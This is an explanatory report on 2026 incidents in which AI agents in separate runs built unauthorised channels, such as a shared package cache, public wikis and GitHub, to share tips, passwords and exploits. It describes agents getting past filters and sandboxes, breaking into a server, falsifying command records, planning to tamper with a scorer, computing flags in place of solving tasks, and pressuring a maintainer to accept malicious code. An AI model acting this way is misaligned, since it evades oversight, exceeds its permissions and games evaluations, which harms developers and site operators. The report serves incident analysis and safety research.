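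Another experiment came closer to joint work. An author agent drafted social media posts and a reviewer agent submitted them. A malicious user asked for a post containing a password and falsely claimed that management had approved it. The agents refused in most runs, but sometimes the author argued that the decision was not theirs to make, and the reviewer gave in. A filter then blocked the post. The reviewer usually stopped there, but in some runs the two agents tried one disguise after another until the password got through, though the user had not asked them to defeat the filter. The most elaborate disguises needed both agents, because only the author could run code and only the reviewer could submit posts.

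In the remaining experiment, a single agent on a backup server found an administrator's password and switched off the server's defences so that it could finish a download. The download was malware that a malicious user had requested. Irregular doesn't report running the other two experiments with one agent doing everything, so its results don't show how much the second agent contributed. It also doesn't name the models or give the number of runs, only phrases such as "some runs" and "most cases". A second agent may even have helped to prevent harm, as the reviewer's refusals often did.

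### Forecasting campaigns without people

Also in March 2026, researchers described what an AI system would need to run a whole campaign without people, and called such systems highly autonomous cyber-capable agents. To qualify, a system would have to match about ten experienced hackers working for several months with up to $1 million, roughly the level of an organised criminal group. The researchers saw GTG-1002 as a possible early preview, but judged that existing systems still struggled to plan over long periods, keep track of their progress and recover from errors.

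Their dates come from the "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model completes half the time. If the horizon is now h and doubles every d months, it reaches a target H after t months:

t = d × log₂(H / h)

The researchers set H, the horizon a campaign needs, at one month of work, about 192 hours. On METR's software tasks, the best horizon in their calculation was 6 hours 34 minutes and doubled every seven months. At that rate, it would reach one month after 4.9 doublings, in late 2028. On cybersecurity tasks measured by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, the horizon was 1 hour 20 minutes and doubled every eight months. It would reach one month after 7.2 doublings, in the second quarter of 2030. If a campaign needed a six-month horizon, the dates would fall between 2030 and early 2032.

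The researchers called this extrapolation naive. A 50% success rate may be too low for steps that an attacker can try only once, and when the researchers required 80%, the software horizon fell from over six hours to 55 minutes. The tests also don't cover several abilities that a long campaign might need, including coordination between agents and staying hidden for months. If a campaign needs all of these, the date when agents could run one depends on the ability that improves most slowly.

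They expected such a system to have to manage five things, including coordination. Its instances would need secure communication, a shared memory and a way to make joint decisions. One design they considered was a swarm that votes on what to do, so that defenders could not stop it by finding a central controller.

Their dates could be too late if agents share context. The time horizon describes what a model achieves in one attempt at a task, but GTG-1002's records already let work continue across sessions and days. A team that keeps good notes might sustain a longer campaign than any of its members could alone. It could also do worse if its agents pass on errors or misunderstand one another as often as they did in the teams Cemri and colleagues studied.

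The researchers also imagined an accident in 2029, in which an American intelligence agency's system breaks out of its sandbox during a test. Months later, a mysterious attacker starts breaking into cloud companies. They thought early systems were unlikely to escape control this way, because a runaway system would have to keep itself running and resist attempts to shut it down. The agents that attacked Hugging Face four months later didn't have to keep themselves running, because OpenAI was running them.

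## From May 2026: Agents in separate runs begin leaving each other messages

In the intrusions up to April 2026, people had built every channel that carried one AI agent's findings to another. In May, agents at OpenAI began to make such channels themselves, although OpenAI had started them in separate runs and meant them to work alone. One channel ran through a server inside OpenAI, and another through a nearly abandoned German website. In July, agents that a British government institute was testing left each other messages on GitHub, a public code-sharing site.

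### How a package cache became a message board

OpenAI's research agents worked in sandboxes, closed computing environments meant to keep them away from other systems. Many tasks needed extra software, so OpenAI ran a package cache where agents could download it without using the internet. The sandboxes separated the agents from one another, but OpenAI gave them all the same password to the cache, which let them write to it as well as read from it.

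The first file that an agent is known to have written there dates from 20 April, but OpenAI begins its account on 8 May. That day, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using documents stored on Google Drive. The agent had no internet access, which made the task impossible, though OpenAI had not intended this. The agent still tried to make the cache fetch the documents. The attempt failed but happened to leave a file behind, which the agent had not intended as a message.

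The first real message came on 12 May, when another agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have the file and might see a note in the cache, so it left one that named the file and asked others to "upload if found!" OpenAI does not report that anyone did. A day later, a second agent in the same experiment needed the same file and looked for it on the internet, which it was allowed to use. It ended up searching Hugging Face with an access key that somebody had left exposed online.

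Also on 13 May, other agents exploring the cache began to find such notes and add their own. The agent that wrote the first note had guessed that other agents existed and would look in the same place. Both were good guesses. The cache was one of the few things a blocked agent could reach, and agents running the same model on similar tasks would probably get stuck in similar ways and explore it too, without having to tell each other where to look.

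By 26 May, agents had found a flaw in the cache that gave them internet access, and OpenAI writes that they relied partly on information from the message board. If so, the messages had already changed what agents did. It's unclear what that information was, because OpenAI's timeline dates the first evidence of agents explicitly sharing the technique to 26 June. The first confirmed two-way exchange on a second copy of the cache dates from 17 June. In May, agents may have picked up hints from the board without answering each other.

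Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the board and some forbidden internet access. The board stayed open for almost six more weeks.

### A break-in, an alert and an outage

In late June, agents used the board while breaking into the cache itself. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. On 26 June, according to OpenAI, agents used a previously unknown flaw to turn the shared password into administrator access. Another agent then used that access to create a permanent account for itself. This agent was running the internal research model, an unreleased OpenAI model that later carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI doesn't explain how the access passed from one agent to the next, but it was probably through the message board. If so, agents used the board not only to swap tips but also to pass on a break-in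 for another agent to continue.

Over the following week, agents installed add-ons that let them run commands on the server, and they posted commands, results and passwords on the board.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a scan of its research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and recognised that the agents were using the cache as a message board and as a way to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. That decision looks bad in hindsight. A test of hacking ability is supposed to produce hacking, so the scan alone would not have shown that the agents had left their assigned targets, but the responders had also identified the message board, which was not part of the test.

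The agents sent so much traffic that the cache stopped working late on 4 July. The next day, responders found the unauthorised account and the add-ons. They took the server offline, kept a copy of its storage and cancelled the agents' passwords. OpenAI writes that eight days after the on-call staff had identified the board, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not appreciate that it existed or why it mattered. The first message board ended when OpenAI brought a rebuilt server online on 6 July, without the shared password for new runs and with the known weak points blocked. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. On 8 July, agents opened a new board on the rebuilt server, and they used this board in the attack on Hugging Face.

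Rebuilding the server cut the agents off from the old messages, but some of what they had gained from those messages may have passed into the model through training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make whatever led to high scores more likely. A later instance can therefore repeat a trick that worked in one training run without having read about it. OpenAI notes that the agents behind the July board ran on a model it had trained while the first board and the route to the internet were open.

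OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, but it doesn't say whether they checked the events of May and June. Redwood Research says its investigation with METR mostly covered 7 to 13 July, and that the earlier incidents from training were out of scope.

### The German wiki

Outsiders discovered the second case. On 4 September 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, researchers working as the Nightingale collective, published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. They had found thousands of messages from AI agents on DSEWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. The site had received only about 20 edits in the previous ten years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

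The agents seem to have been answering research questions under a time limit. OpenAI apparently let them read web pages but, with a few exceptions, not send anything to a website. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, explains how they got around this restriction. Browsers normally use one type of request to read a page and another to submit text, and OpenAI's filter blocked most requests of the second type. Some old wiki software accepts edits through either type, so an agent could edit a page with a request the filter allowed. Willison thinks the agents knew about this weakness and searched for wikis that had it.

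On 11 May, one day before the first note appeared in OpenAI's package cache, agents made test edits on a practice page of another wiki. The timing may be a coincidence, because OpenAI has said the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face, and the two groups of agents had different tasks and restrictions. A shared cause, such as similar training, could also explain it.

Agents started posting lists of links on DSEWiki on 24 May, and a human moderator cleaned up on 2 June. Activity rose sharply on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits over the next week, or roughly one every 45 seconds. It fell to zero on 22 June, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July. Visitors linked to OpenAI had come to the site before the activity stopped, so the researchers inferred that the company had found the agents and shut them down.

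Answers made up much of what the agents exchanged. They also traded ways to cheat on tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing, according to Seetharaman and Satter's Reuters report from the day of publication, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) mentions posts about attacking the wiki's pages and impersonating its moderators. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that the efforts to tamper with the site amounted to attempted hacking. OpenAI disputed this.

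The clearest sign that agents were reading the board and reacting to events comes from 19 June, when a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. An agent noticed the order, warned the others and gave them the address of a backup page whose name began with ZZZ, so that the moderator would reach it last.

The researchers could see only the posts, not the agents' reasoning or scores, so they could not establish how many agents used an answer they had read or whether the wiki improved their results. The case is strong evidence that agents in separate runs can find each other in public and keep a channel open despite opposition, but it is weak evidence about attacks. Reuters judged the behaviour closer to spam than to hacking, and the known damage at DSEWiki was the hours its operator spent cleaning up.

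Other traces of the same agents are closer to the password sharing that forecasters had in mind. Kenneth DeGraff, a software developer, found that agents had collected access keys that people had left exposed online and used them to query a crime statistics site run by the FBI. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reports that agents also requested one news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times. These requests wrote the agents' FBI queries, and one person's access key, into a log that anyone could read. The stakes were low, since the site publishes its data and almost anyone can get a key. The researchers said the agents had only got around restrictions on automated use and had not hacked a private database.

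It is unclear how so many agents ended up at the same obscure wiki. Willison suggests that training may have put its address into the model. If a few agents found DSEWiki by searching, got answers there and scored well, the adjusted parameters might have made later agents more likely to go straight to it. This would be another case of slow transfer through training, with the wiki as a second channel. Willison asked OpenAI to confirm the idea and offered no test of it. Agents could also have found the wiki independently, by running similar searches for old wiki software.

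### Why the published counts differ

Published counts of activity on the German wiki range from more than 15,000 to 18,000. Seetharaman and Satter report more than 15,000 edits, SiliconANGLE roughly 17,000 posts on DSEWiki, and Ars Technica 18,000 messages. ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* also gives a total of about 18,000 posts, and counts nearly 17,000 of them as edits to the wiki. The sources therefore seem to be counting the same activity in different ways.

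Reports also differ on how long the activity lasted. Ars Technica reported six weeks, which fits the period from the first posts on DSEWiki to the last burst in July. Others reported about two months, which is closer to the span starting with the first test edits elsewhere.

None of these figures gives the number of agents. Ars Technica reports 3,700 distinct names, which works out at about five messages per name, but agents can use more than one name or choose the same name as another agent. About half the names suggested a link to OpenAI. The names alone were poor evidence of where the agents came from, since anyone can call themselves "OpenAIResearcher". Server logs suggested that the agents came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own.

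The number of other sites is much less certain. Five days after the first report, Satter and Seetharaman's *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* compared the findings of six sets of investigators. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 further sites, and Von Arx's group had 23 credible finds. Nolan reported 12. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports at least 14 but says that much of the activity is unconfirmed and most is not tied to any company.

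The investigators mostly looked for text or usernames identical to those on the German wiki, or for questions that few people would ask, such as how common cancer is in Iowa. A long string of matching text is much stronger evidence than a matching topic, so each investigator's total depends on which matches they accepted. Reuters could not check every site, but everyone it spoke to put the number of sites above ten. Most agreed on a core group of wikis, text-storage sites and link shorteners. One was a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, where agents made nearly 30 edits between May and July.

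### What OpenAI disclosed

Seetharaman and Satter reported that OpenAI officials had learned of the wiki activity weeks before the researchers published. Four people told them that some at the company, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to investigate agent activity more widely. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident.

On 5 September, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not told the public about what it called the "wiki incident". Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI considered it misalignment similar to cases it had already disclosed, and argued that the industry had no standard for reporting such behaviour. OpenAI promised to publish a framework for doing so. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki from OpenAI, but would not say when. Tyler Johnston,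 who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, pointed out that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events.

By 9 September, OpenAI was reviewing its agents' activity more broadly and had "not identified other activity matching the severity or scale of Hugging Face". That does not rule out smaller cases. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DSEWiki and five other affected wikis, told Reuters that OpenAI had not contacted him.

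OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack does not cover the wiki. Its timeline dates the earliest confirmed file that agents wrote to an external platform to 26 May, but agents had been editing public wikis since 11 May. OpenAI told Reuters that the wiki activity was unrelated and would not have belonged in the report. Still, anyone relying on the report alone would have underestimated how early and how often agents were opening channels.

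Von Arx and colleagues found the wiki because its edit history was public and they went looking. After the attack on Hugging Face, they asked the Chinese model Kimi K3 what kinds of software an agent could write to while only appearing to read, and old wikis were among its answers. That method can't reveal a message board on a company's internal server. The number of known cases is therefore a minimum, and we can infer little from it about how common such boards are at other developers.

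### Agents under test in Britain

The third case involved a different developer's model. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a security challenge 122 times with seven models to compare two practice networks. It had switched off the developers' filters against misuse and allowed internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, describes 19 actions, across ten runs, that went beyond the test and affected, or were meant to affect, real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

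One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also gave instructions for reusing accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. AISI doesn't name the model in this passage, but it was very probably Mythos 5, because so few of the actions came from any other model.

The borrowed accounts were more useful to the later agents than advice, because an agent can test an account by trying it but has to decide whether to believe a claim about a network. Borrowing an account also saves the time needed to create one, and the account comes with any history and contacts the first agent had built up. AISI's summary doesn't show whether the borrowed accounts brought any agent closer to solving the challenge.

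In the most serious case, an agent invented several people and used them to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. A human maintainer refused. AISI describes this as the work of one agent, so it is not an example of a joint attack. AISI found no resulting real-world harm and could not yet tell how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test.

AISI had given the agents internet access, so they could reach GitHub without escaping any restrictions. But they had to come up with the idea of leaving messages there for agents in separate runs, and later agents had to recognise that the messages were meant for them.

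### OpenAI's explanation from training

OpenAI traces its agents' behaviour to how it trains models to work in teams. Its frontier models learn to start subagents and exchange information with them through an official collaboration tool, which training rewards because it helps with the tasks. OpenAI believes the models generalised from this and learned that contact with other agents is useful even when nobody has provided a tool for it. In rare cases during training, agents communicated through improvised channels while the official tool was switched off. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which probably made agents more likely to think of using the package cache as a message board later.

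To see how common this was, OpenAI reviewed agents' written reasoning from one of the internal research model's training runs. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but the rate of more serious cases, such as passing on data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply. OpenAI plotted the serious cases on a magnified scale, so they were probably still a small part of the total. If these measurements are right, training mainly changed what agents passed to each other and had little effect on how often they communicated.

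The flat rate doesn't fit well with part of the explanation, because if training had steadily rewarded improvised channels, agents should have used them more and more. Perhaps they were already using nearly every opportunity to communicate, or perhaps only the serious exchanges raised their scores. OpenAI doesn't discuss this. Its review could also have missed agents that communicated without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

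OpenAI also has not shown that the behaviour began with the collaboration tool. It could test this by training two otherwise identical models, one with the tool and one without, and counting how often each improvises a channel, but it reports no such experiment. Other parts of its account would explain much of the behaviour without the tool. It trained the internal research model to be persistent and gave agents some tasks that they could not complete as intended, and agents often left notes simply as a memory for themselves. A persistent agent that is stuck will explore whatever it can reach and will eventually find another agent's notes.

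The AISI case supports the same conclusion, though not decisively. OpenAI didn't train Mythos 5, so this kind of behaviour doesn't require OpenAI's particular tool. But Anthropic also builds products in which agents work in teams, and may have trained the same tendency into its models. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe no permitted solution existed, which resembles the impossible tasks at OpenAI. However, AISI found that agents sometimes overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed.

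As of 9 September, OpenAI had not publicly explained why its agents used the wikis, and how to prevent it depends on the cause. If the main cause is training with a collaboration tool, a developer could teach its models to use only approved channels, and OpenAI plans to expand its training on interactions between agents. If persistence and a blocked task are enough to cause it, almost any capable agent might do the same, and developers would have to find and close every place where one run can leave text for another.

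## 8 to 13 July 2026: How about 1,200 isolated agents shared work

On 8 July, agents opened a message board on OpenAI's rebuilt package cache. This is the best-documented case of AI agents sharing context without permission, because METR could compare the messages with the written reasoning of the agents that sent and read them.

### From one request for help to 1,200 agents

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a practice program, called the target, through one specified flaw and bring back a flag, a hidden piece of text that proves the break-in worked. For many tasks this was impossible, because the specified flaw did not give enough access. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. The board therefore mostly attracted agents that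 were stuck. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join.

PHASEONE10841, one of the stuck agents, had found a flaw that let it create directories (folders) on the cache. Seven hours later, it concluded that the flaw could never yield the flag. It had also noticed other agents using the same server and reasoned that some might have the same task or a related one. At about 23:00 UTC on 8 July, it created a directory whose name was a request for ideas. A smaller board had existed elsewhere on the server for about five hours, but PHASEONE10841 didn't know about it.

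Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953, so the pace had dropped by about a third. The pace rose again when OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Most agents in the tests never found the board, according to Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

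The most useful result shared on the board was a way to compute the flags from public information, without breaking into anything. An agent suggested it within an hour. An agent with an impossible task could not check the method because it had no genuine flag to compare. Another agent, whose task was solvable, captured its flag in the intended way and confirmed that the computed flag matched. The agents in METR's study did all this in less than four hours.

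OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted the computed flags, but the agents didn't know that. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected a scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its computed flag, because they thought its transcript would show this. Most of the large projects on the board were attempts to get around this imagined check.

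### Names, questions and replies

An agent posted a message by creating a directory with the message as its name, and read the board by listing the directories. The listing tool sorted names in reverse alphabetical order, so agents started their messages with "zz" to put them above the server's ordinary contents.

The board had no accounts, so agents made up their own names. Many names included a task number, which helped agents with the same task find each other and form teams. METR traced messages to their senders and found that a name usually referred to the same agent each time. Agents often stated whom a message was for and where to reply. Some also gave their remaining budget, so others knew how much work they could still take on. METR counted 24,778 messages in a recognisable "to" or "from" form and suspects that the true number of targeted messages is much higher.

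In one exchange, an agent asked a second agent for an attack that the second appeared to have developed against a similar program. The second agent explained that its attack was for a different program, offered to review the first agent's work and listed what it would need to see. The agent teams that Cemri and colleagues studied often failed because agents did not clarify things in this way.

METR sorted the board's entries from 7 to 13 July by their wording:

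| Kind of entry | Number |
|---|---|
| Information and ideas, including replies | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Coordination, such as assignments, holds and vetoes | 3,810 |
| Automated logs | 3,115 |
| Files | 5,161 (in 972,978 pieces) |
| Unsorted entries | 75,169 |

The first row includes greetings and simple acknowledgements, so it overstates how many ideas agents exchanged. Only about one in twenty sorted messages dealt with coordination. METR suspects most unsorted entries are stray pieces of files. AI agents wrote most of the sorting rules, and METR is not fully confident that the rules work as intended.

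### Files and mailboxes

Directory names have a length limit, so to send a file, an agent encoded it as text, cut the text into pieces and created a directory for each piece. Many agents had scripts for this. In the full record, which runs to 19 July, METR identified 5,855 files with an average of about 180 pieces each. It could decode 4,489 of the files. The rest were corrupted or incomplete, so some transfers probably failed for the agents too.

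Files let agents pass on working tools, which a receiver could test without trusting the sender. METR also scored messages by how much they changed what their readers did. The highest-scoring post was a bundle of code for one of the large projects. The scores were very uneven, but METR squared them before adding them up, which exaggerates the difference between important and unimportant messages.

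Agents also backed up their own notes on the board, because a reset could erase their recent memory. After one reset, an agent found messages it did not remember sending.

The board soon became too long to read. On the evening of 9 July, an agent reported that listing the top level produced 14 megabytes of text. At roughly four characters per token, that is about 3.5 million tokens, more than three times the one-million-token context windows of Anthropic's current models. The agent created a mailbox, a directory where others could leave messages for it, but no other agent used it.

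About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and created an inbox where it asked others to post. A few minutes later it replied to an agent with the same task, but that agent had no inbox yet, so the reply went to the top level as before. Around five hours after that, the other agent began using the inbox and created its own. Eventually an agent outside this exchange inspected another agent's inbox, reasoned that a short list would be easier to read than the whole board, and copied the idea. Its inbox collected 124 entries. METR counted 19,504 messages that used mailboxes by the end of 13 July.

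### Ownership, holds and signatures

Agents often depended on the same resource, such as a file in the cache or a hacked server that gave them internet access. They began to name one agent as the owner of each resource, and the owner decided when others could use or change it. An agent could post HOLD to ask others to wait, GO to let them proceed, or STOP or VETO to block a plan. Nothing on the server enforced these words, but Cotra says that agents mostly followed them.

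In one case, a team had put a modified target in the cache, and only one agent, which METR calls B, was supposed to write to it. The file disappeared and B stopped answering. Agent D had a copy. In its reasoning, D weighed the harm of breaking the one-writer rule against the harm of leaving the file missing. It found that a third agent had once waited for a set time before making an emergency change. D announced its own countdown, received no veto and uploaded its copy. When B returned, it thanked D and took over monitoring.

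A veto could also stop a plan altogether. One agent proposed on the board that it email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system, and the first agent did not send the email.

These rules relied on knowing who had issued an order, but anyone could post under any name. At about 07:00 on 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another agent and triggered an action. Within an hour, an agent that was coordinating work that day began to sign its messages cryptographically. The sender signs each message with a secret key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the holder of the secret key wrote the message. Nineteen agents published keys in a little over two hours, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of the day. A signature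 could show that two messages came from the same agent, but not that the agent had any right to the name or job it claimed.

### How a set of notes produced a coordinator

At about 08:30 on 9 July, a newcomer posted that it had the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger remaining budget. It asked for full notes and promised credit and collaboration. PHASEONE10841, which was closer to the end of its budget, reasoned that the newcomer could "take over research". It posted an encoded file of findings and unfinished projects. In a separate message, it explained that the agents on the board could already compute flags but expected a strict scorer to reject them.

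The newcomer inherited both the notes and the mistaken belief about the scorer. It was poisoned itself, so it had to make a computed flag look legitimate and hide the evidence that it had already seen one. It considered three approaches: replacing the target with an easier version, falsifying the record of an agent's actions, and interfering with the scorer. It noted in its reasoning that there were "too many duplicate efforts" and that it should build a way to delegate and "not own everything".

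For example, it delegated parts of its work on falsifying records. At 09:41 it told another agent which parts it had started on and suggested others for that agent to take. Forty minutes later, it assigned a separate part to an agent with a small budget and listed the areas to avoid because others were covering them. It sent seven more assignments on the subject between noon and 13:00. It also published its early findings, with code, and asked two agents to audit them.

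The newcomer had set the problem and divided up the early work, but other agents then made the main advances. One posted the first widely used technique that afternoon, and at least 30 agents had reproduced it by the end of the day. Others improved it on 11 July, until an agent could make its record show one command while it ran another. At least a dozen agents contributed to the research, and nearly a hundred reproduced the results.

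METR estimates that the newcomer sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share was closer to 20% on 9 July and about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators had become busier. These figures are rough because METR combined two methods of counting assignments. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, 9 had received an assignment that came from the newcomer, directly or through other agents. The sample is small, so the true share of agents could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

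These figures measure the newcomer's reach better than its influence. Many agents were already working on the same projects before it arrived, so some assignments may have told agents to do what they would have done anyway. The other 90% of assignments came from elsewhere, so the board had several coordinators at a time rather than a single orchestrator running one team. Agents also often divided their assignments and passed parts on. The newcomer's influence is clearest in a project that had stalled until the newcomer took an interest in it.

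### Experiments that put an agent's own task at risk

An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it could never see the scorer run. On 9 July, an agent called 49903 suggested that agents could leave a script behind before submitting, which would post to the board when the scorer started. METR calls these scripts trip-wires. A faulty trip-wire could stop the scorer from working and make the agent fail its task, and even a successful one helped only the agents that were still running.

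Several agents near the end of their budgets tried it. Some set off their own trip-wires by accident and posted apologies for the false alarms. A few succeeded, but they reported only that something had read the flag. Interest then faded until the newcomer assigned a series of owners to the project and told them to recruit agents that were about to finish. The attempts on 10 July seem to have failed. Early on 11 July, the recruiters found URI23816B, and other agents sent it advice and code. After it submitted its answer, its trip-wire posted the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. Later agents used this to design more precise trip-wires.

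Other experiments put the agents' own targets at risk. Agents had built easier versions of some targets and put them in the cache, but they needed the system to load these in place of the originals. Some agents tried to take down their own targets, hoping the system would then load the easier versions. If it didn't, an agent had no way to restore its target and would almost certainly fail its task. One agent told another to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". METR saw no successful replacement by 13 July.

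Recruiters could be insistent. One agent promised to take part in such an experiment, then asked for a two-hour delay. Another replied that it was already poisoned and had nothing to lose, while the information could save hundreds of others. In its reasoning, the first agent mentioned a gut feeling against throwing away its remaining budget, but concluded that "continuity and fairness" favoured going ahead. METR did not confirm whether the agent went ahead.

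Most of these agents did not think they were giving up much, because they had little budget left or believed they were poisoned. Even agent 49903, which had invented the trip-wire, removed its own trip-wire minutes before submitting because it estimated that the risk to its task outweighed the little that others would learn. Cotra concludes that the agents' altruism was "not absolute", since they made sacrifices when the benefit to others was large but often refused when it was small. Even so, METR did not notice agents using others' work without contributing.

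The poisoned agents misjudged what they stood to lose. OpenAI did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so they could still have passed by submitting the computed one. Some risked a good chance of passing to learn how to get around a check that OpenAI was not running.

### Where the coordination failed

Agents duplicated a great deal of work despite the newcomer's efforts, and two invented the mailbox separately. A discovery was of little use to the group until an agent packaged it for others and advertised it. At least three agents appear to have falsified a command's output before the agent whose technique caught on did, although METR warns that its reconstructed times could be wrong. Two of the three do not seem to have posted code that others could easily use, and the third stopped running about 22 seconds after it succeeded.

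Agents also ignored holds. One agent obeyed a hold but noted that many others were violating it and had probably overwhelmed the queue. Another posted a hold, then found that somebody had since changed a shared code repository, so its next job would have run the wrong program. In a third case, an agent proposed a risky action and promised to wait for vetoes, but it waited only about 40 seconds before treating silence as consent. An agent in the middle of a long step might not have looked at the board in that time.

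Signatures had a similar weakness. For one agent, a signature made an order more persuasive but no safer. The agent considered verifying the signed message, decided that it looked genuine and ran the script it had received. It then reported that it had acted on "signed" authority.

Wrong theories spread too. When OpenAI's system began resetting agents, some agents blamed a lack of memory, until others reported resets with hardly any memory in use. One agent then claimed that resets came at regular intervals and told a team to prepare for the next one at a set time. No reset came then, and other agents quickly rejected the claim. Two days later, another agent made a similar prediction from the gap between two waves of resets, which also proved wrong, but it persuaded several agents, including URI23816B, to hurry their experiments.

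Some mistakes ended runs. One agent urged another to try forcing a reset with a method that might permanently crash it. The second agent announced the test and never returned. Within ten minutes, others were warning everyone on the board not to repeat it, which limited the damage. In another case, several agents ran the same dangerous experiment at nearly the same time, and all went silent before anyone could post a warning. METR did not confirm that the experiment had stopped them.

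The agents could check their theories about resets against what happened next, so they corrected them. They could not test their belief about the scorer this way, because any agent still running had not yet learned its result. That is probably why the belief survived for days among hundreds of agents, while bad predictions about resets lasted only hours. Because the agents shared notes, every new agent started with the same error, and hearing it from so many others may have made it look better supported than it was.

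The group could also lose many members at once. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped together, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face. METR doesn't know why. Activity fell sharply, but the board and its files remained. Other agents were coordinating work there the next day, and another group found the board after 13 July and adopted its system of signatures.

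### What METR could check

METR's two main sources were a copy of the board and its set of about 1,300 transcripts. The copy had about 1.2 million entries, most of them pieces of files. To test how complete the transcripts were, METR took 100 random messages and tried to find where in the transcripts an agent wrote each one. It succeeded for 93 and identified a likely sender for nearly all the others. It concluded that the transcripts cover a bit over 90% of the activity on the board from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI estimates that at least 95% of the unauthorised messages on the server went through this board. METR could not fully count the files that agents exchanged on outside services.

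METR did not get this coverage until its third visit. OpenAI had selected the first transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and the same kind of test showed that they contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. Before the third visit, Cotra says, the investigators could not tell whether the talk of holds and vetoes was working coordination or "some sort of weird play-acting". They could settle this only by following projects from one agent to the next. The evidence for real coordination therefore comes from two days' work with the full data.

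METR also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, far more than three people could check. It missed data, invented differences between two sets of transcripts and often adopted the point of view of the agents it described. It had also taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. Two of METR's twelve automated searches looked for large joint projects and team structures, but the investigators did not have time to read much of the resulting analysis. The individual stories that METR traced through several agents are therefore stronger evidence than its general statements about how well the agents worked together.

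The transcripts are not entirely reliable. At least 96 contain false records of commands, although every case METR found was a small, obvious test. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless those logs differ from the transcripts OpenAI gave METR. METR had not seen OpenAI's report when it published its own, so it did not address the conflict.

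OpenAI asked for the outside analysis and also limited it to the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The period OpenAI defined for METR formally began on 26 June, but nearly all the data METR reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The investigators could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove confidential information and allowed only thirty verbatim extracts of the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased many others. METR says the removals did not matter to its conclusions, except where noted. It took no payment, but acknowledges considering whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

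There is little else to compare it with. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on OpenAI's report, criticizes it for quoting almost none of the models' reasoning.

### Could one agent have done the same?

METR believes the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. The evidence for this varies by milestone.

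It is strongest for information that no single agent could get. A lone agent could have left a trip-wire, but it would not have been running to read the result. An agent with an impossible task could have guessed how to compute its flag, but it needed an agent with a solvable task to confirm the guess. More time or computing power would not have removed either obstacle. Several copies of one agent could have overcome both, but only if they could pass on what they learned.

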